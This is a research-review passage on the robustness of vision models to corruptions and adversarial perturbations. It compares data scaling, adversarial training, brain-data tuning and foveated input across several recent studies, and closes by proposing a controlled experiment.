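Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Despite the title, their attacks use no gradients and have no size limit. They are visible changes in six groups: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from other photographs, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R. The failure rate is the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after the change, averaged over the six groups. It roughly followed

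$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.5 - 3.16 \log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion lowers the predicted rate from 36% to 23%. Part of that drop may be due to model size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger.

The best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of images. It was trained without labels on about 140 million selected images, and the formula predicts a failure rate of about 30% for a training set of that size. The best SigLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, trained on about 155 times as much data and did almost as well. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than the amount of data.

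Large training sets don't remove adversarial perturbations. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe attacks that computed perturbations on CLIP and then used them to push larger vision-language models toward chosen answers. Adversarial training is still the standard to beat. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues set against each other had all undergone it on ImageNet, with these results:

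| Classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so it could be off by about three points. Reznik and colleagues consulted the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025, and newer models may do better. VOneResNet50, by comparison, scored 1.2% at the same budget under PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

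Adversarial training also works on models already pretrained on web-scale data. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies it to CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, with perturbations of up to 4/255 for the CLIP models. This also brought the models' measures of image similarity 3 to 7% closer to people's judgements. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training while pretraining vision-language models. A biological stage would therefore have to add something to adversarial training or match it more efficiently.

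### Brain data and front ends

No published experiment seems to have measured the robustness of a CLIP or DINO model with a simulated retina or V1 in front of it. Inhibited self-attention adds a V1-inspired mechanism to transformers, but its reported gains come from networks trained on ImageNet.

Researchers have tuned pretrained transformers on brain recordings, though mainly to improve neural predictivity. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, first measured how well more than 600 models predicted eight sets of recordings from macaques and people. They described the effect of pretraining with the curve

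$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

Here $S$ is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise, and $X$ is the amount of data, computation or parameters. The other symbols are fitted constants. As $X$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and $S$ levels off at $E$. This happened for every set of recordings, so enlarging a model of the same kind eventually stops making it more brain-like.

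Gokce and colleagues then trained on the neural recordings themselves. They alternated batches of labelled ImageNet pictures with batches of pictures that people or monkeys had viewed. For the viewed pictures, the network had to predict the neural responses through a linear mapping that the researchers had fitted beforehand and frozen, so training could improve the predictions only by changing the network.

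In a small transformer, ViT-S, the average correlation rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The largest improvement among five architectures was from 0.539 to 0.547. These gains are tiny, but they usually carried over to recordings that the network had not trained on, even between fMRI and EEG. A control with shuffled recordings suggests that the gains come from the neural data. They also grew with the number of recordings and had not levelled off when all the available data was used.

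The main results cover predictivity and ordinary accuracy but not robustness. We can't infer the effect on robustness from the change in predictivity, as the VOneNets with and without noise showed. The closest robustness test is still the EEG experiment by Guo and colleagues, which used a network pretrained only on ImageNet.

The results in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* concern only the reverse effect, that adversarial training makes a web-scale model more like the brain.

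Human behaviour may be a more useful source of training data for large models. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a method that adjusts a model's internal similarities to match people's judgements of which objects are alike. A simple linear adjustment improved learning from few examples and the detection of unusual images, but only in models trained on billions of images. Smaller models also needed to learn from a teacher network trained to imitate the judgements. Human-derived information therefore does not always matter less as training data grows, although this result does not concern brain recordings or resistance to attack.

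### Foveated input on a fixed budget

Gizdov, Ullman and Harari (2025), in *Seeing More with Less*, tested foveation on five models that answer questions about pictures. They kept about 3% of each picture's pixels, either concentrated around a central fixation point or spread evenly, and then filled in the gaps to make a full-size image. The supplement to *Seeing more with less* gives the accuracies. MDETR answered questions from a different set than the other models:

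| Model | All pixels | 3%, foveated | 3%, even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 78.3% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.1% | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.5% | 66.4% | 66.5% |
| ViLT | 81.6% | 64.9% | 63.0% |
| MDETR | 61.7% | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| MDETR, fine-tuned on sampled images | 61.7% | 54.3% | 53.3% |

Foveation helps four of the five models by 0.8 to 2.7 points. LLaVA's small gain is uncertain, because moving the fixation point 100 pixels toward the corners changed its accuracy by about as much (a standard deviation of 0.75 points). With 3% of the pixels, LLaVA keeps 84% of its full accuracy when the samples are foveated and 83% when they are evenly spaced, so most of that accuracy doesn't depend on foveation.

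The last two rows suggest that training can replace part of the benefit of foveation. After fine-tuning, MDETR does much better with both kinds of sampling, and the advantage of foveation shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.0. But the number of samples that land on an object may not explain all of that advantage. Gizdov and colleagues also trained an object detector, DETR, from scratch and tested it on objects that received the same number of samples under both schemes. It found slightly more of them with foveated images (average recall of 38.5) than with evenly sampled ones (37.1).

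This method reduces the pixels that a camera has to record or send, but not the computation inside the models, which still receive a full-size image. *FOVI* reduces both. It samples the image unevenly, groups neighbouring samples into patches, and gives these to DINOv3, a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection. The researchers adapted the layer that reads the patches and the first half of the network using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additions to the existing weights. In a pilot test on 100 ImageNet categories, this did about 30% better than leaving the network frozen and about 10% better than retraining all of it.

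The table gives ImageNet accuracy and computation in billions of operations per image:

| Version of DINOv3 | Fixations | Pixels | Operations | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 172 | 87.1% |
| Large, foveated | 1 | 3,976 | 58 | 84.4% |
| Large, foveated | 3 | 11,928 | 175 | 85.3% |
| Small, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 6.2 | 79.4% |
| Small, foveated | 1 | 3,976 | 2.0 | 70.0% |
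| Small, even low resolution | 1 | 4,096 | 2.0 | 69.3% |
| Small, foveated | 3 | 11,928 | 6.1 | 73.5% |
| Small, even low resolution | 3 | 12,288 | 6.1 | 72.6% |

With one fixation, the large model keeps nearly all of its accuracy while using 8% of the pixels and a third of the computation. When the small model samples the same number of pixels evenly instead of foveating, its accuracy drops by only 0.7 points with one fixation and 0.9 with three, so most of the saving comes from using fewer pixels. There is no such comparison for the large model.

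At this image size, the large foveated model no longer saves computation once it makes three fixations. It then needs slightly more than the original model does for the whole image, and it is still less accurate. Foveation can save more computation on large images, because each patch in a transformer exchanges information with every other patch. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many exchanges. Twenty fixations at the resolution used here take about a hundredth of the computation of one pass over an image 1,024 pixels wide.

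Choosing where to look can matter more than the sampling pattern. In *GazeVLM* (2025), three vision-language models received a limited amount of visual input, either as the whole picture at low resolution or as selected regions. Regions chosen by gaze that matched the question beat the low-resolution picture by 8 to 15 points, while regions chosen because they stood out visually did worse than it in all three models. In *Foveated Reasoning* (2026), the model chooses regions itself by requesting detail while it works out an answer. Pramod and Deza point out that, unlike an eye, the model inspects selected regions at uniformly high resolution.

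### Does foveation make these models more robust?

Pramod and Deza write that foveated sampling can improve both the performance and the robustness of existing transformers, citing two studies. One, by Gizdov and colleagues, measured accuracy with few pixels but not resistance to corruption or attack. The other tested corrupted images, but it used transformers trained for the study and did not add foveation to an existing large model.

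That second study, Maruya, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation as a self-supervision signal*, starts from a common way to train without labels. A program hides some patches of an image, and the network learns to fill them in. Maruya and colleagues compared three ways of hiding them:

- The blank version removes the patches completely.
- The blur version blurs them all equally.
- The retinal version keeps one random patch sharp and blurs the others more strongly the farther they are from it.

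They then fine-tuned each network to classify clean images. Both kinds of blur led to better classification than blanking, including when the test images were corrupted or the training set was small. Equal blur also brought these benefits, so they don't depend on a fovea. They may come from training the network to add detail to a coarse picture rather than to invent missing parts.

Maruya and colleagues propose a familiar explanation. Networks trained with blank patches relied on finer patterns, and this reliance correlated with lower classification accuracy (−0.73). The explanation calls for caution because Shao and colleagues' fMRI-trained networks showed an even stronger correlation between frequency preference and robustness, which turned out not to be causal.

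In *How Predictive Reconstruction and Fixation Integration Create High-Resolution Vision from Sparse Samples*, an early version of the work, Maruya, Adeli and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on CIFAR-10. It averaged 74.9% accuracy with blurred patches and 70.7% with blank ones. A gain on such small images may not carry over to a model like DINOv3.

Foveation has also improved predictions from a pretrained video model. In *Using Motion-guided Foveation to Improve Physical Prediction in Latent Representation Video Models*, presented at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, Sun, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) foveated videos of interacting objects. They trained small classifiers to predict the outcome from the internal activity of two models, one of which was V-JEPA, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos in its own internal representation.

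The score here is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A fixed central fovea raised this score by 9.8% when the researchers evaluated each scene type separately. On scene types held out from training, a fovea that followed motion gave the largest gain, 4.3%. The second result shows a form of generalization, but neither experiment tested robustness to noise or adversarial perturbations. A comparison with evenly blurred or cropped videos would show whether the gains require a fovea or only a less distracting background.

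*From Clutter to Clarity* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that FocL, a method that trains a classifier on foveated views centred on objects, made the classifier more resistant to attack. The average size of the perturbation needed to change a label rose by about 62%. However, ordinary networks fail at such small perturbations that the classifier could still be easy to fool after this increase.

FocL can also use a large pretrained model, Segment Anything, to find the objects. The combination gained around 7% on ImageNet and up to 8% on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs were collected later. Because the gains are nearly equal, most of the improvement on ImageNet-V2 probably reflects better recognition in general. Segment Anything is used here to locate objects for the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether foveation would make Segment Anything itself more robust.

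Foveation can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing another. *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks retrained on log-polar images coped better with rotation and zoom but became more sensitive to the position of the fixation point. Moving that point distorts a log-polar image instead of just shifting it.

### The missing experiment

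Cost is one reason why nobody has settled the question. Gizdov and colleagues argue that a full test of foveation on models such as LLaVA would mean retraining everything from the start, including CLIP, which took about 20 days on 592 graphics processors. But the success of low-rank adaptation in *FOVI* suggests a cheaper way to test front ends. Researchers could take one pretrained model, such as DINOv3, and adapt several copies with the same images and the same number of training steps:

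1. One copy gets no new stage, to measure the effect of the extra training.
2. One gets a V1 or retinal stage with neural noise.
3. One gets ordinary filters that pass the same spatial frequencies, with noise of the same strength.
4. One undergoes adversarial training.

Comparing the second copy with the third would show whether the biological details matter. Comparing two further copies, one tuned on real brain recordings and the other on shuffled ones, would show whether the neural data matter. Gokce and colleagues have released their code and model checkpoints, so part of this work might need little new training.

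The tests should include distortions that are rare on the web, such as those in LAION-C. They should also combine AutoAttack with adaptive attacks that average over the noise, at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. An improvement at 1/255 alone would only repeat what VOneNet has shown in smaller networks.

### Can data replace the priors?

Gokce and colleagues' results support the view that large-scale pretraining can replace a biological prior, at least for neural predictivity. With very little pretraining, CORnet-S, a convolutional network with feedback connections modelled on the ventral stream, predicted brain responses far better than transformers did. The gap narrowed as the training sets grew, and transformers eventually overtook CORnet-S. If robustness follows the same pattern, a built-in V1 front end would mainly help networks that have too little data to learn equally useful filters. The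 pattern is likely to hold for corruptions, since a web-scale model has already been trained on many blurred and noisy photographs.

By the same reasoning, priors should remain useful where data is scarce. The blur-trained networks of Maruya and colleagues kept their advantage with smaller training sets, and FocL reached higher accuracy with roughly 56% fewer training images when it was given the objects' locations. Such methods might be worth trying on medical images or images from a new type of sensor, which neither study tested.

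Adversarial perturbations are a stronger reason to keep looking for biological priors, because ordinary photographs contain no examples of them, however many a model sees. Adversarial training has so far protected models against these perturbations far better than any biological method, but AutoAttack still lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained Swin-L by 17 points.

Models also have room to improve on distortions they weren't trained to handle. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50s on images covered by coloured geometric masks. The networks then coped with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colours. Six people, choosing among ten categories, stayed above 93% accuracy at every mask strength tested, while most of the networks compared often became much less accurate even under the faintest mask.
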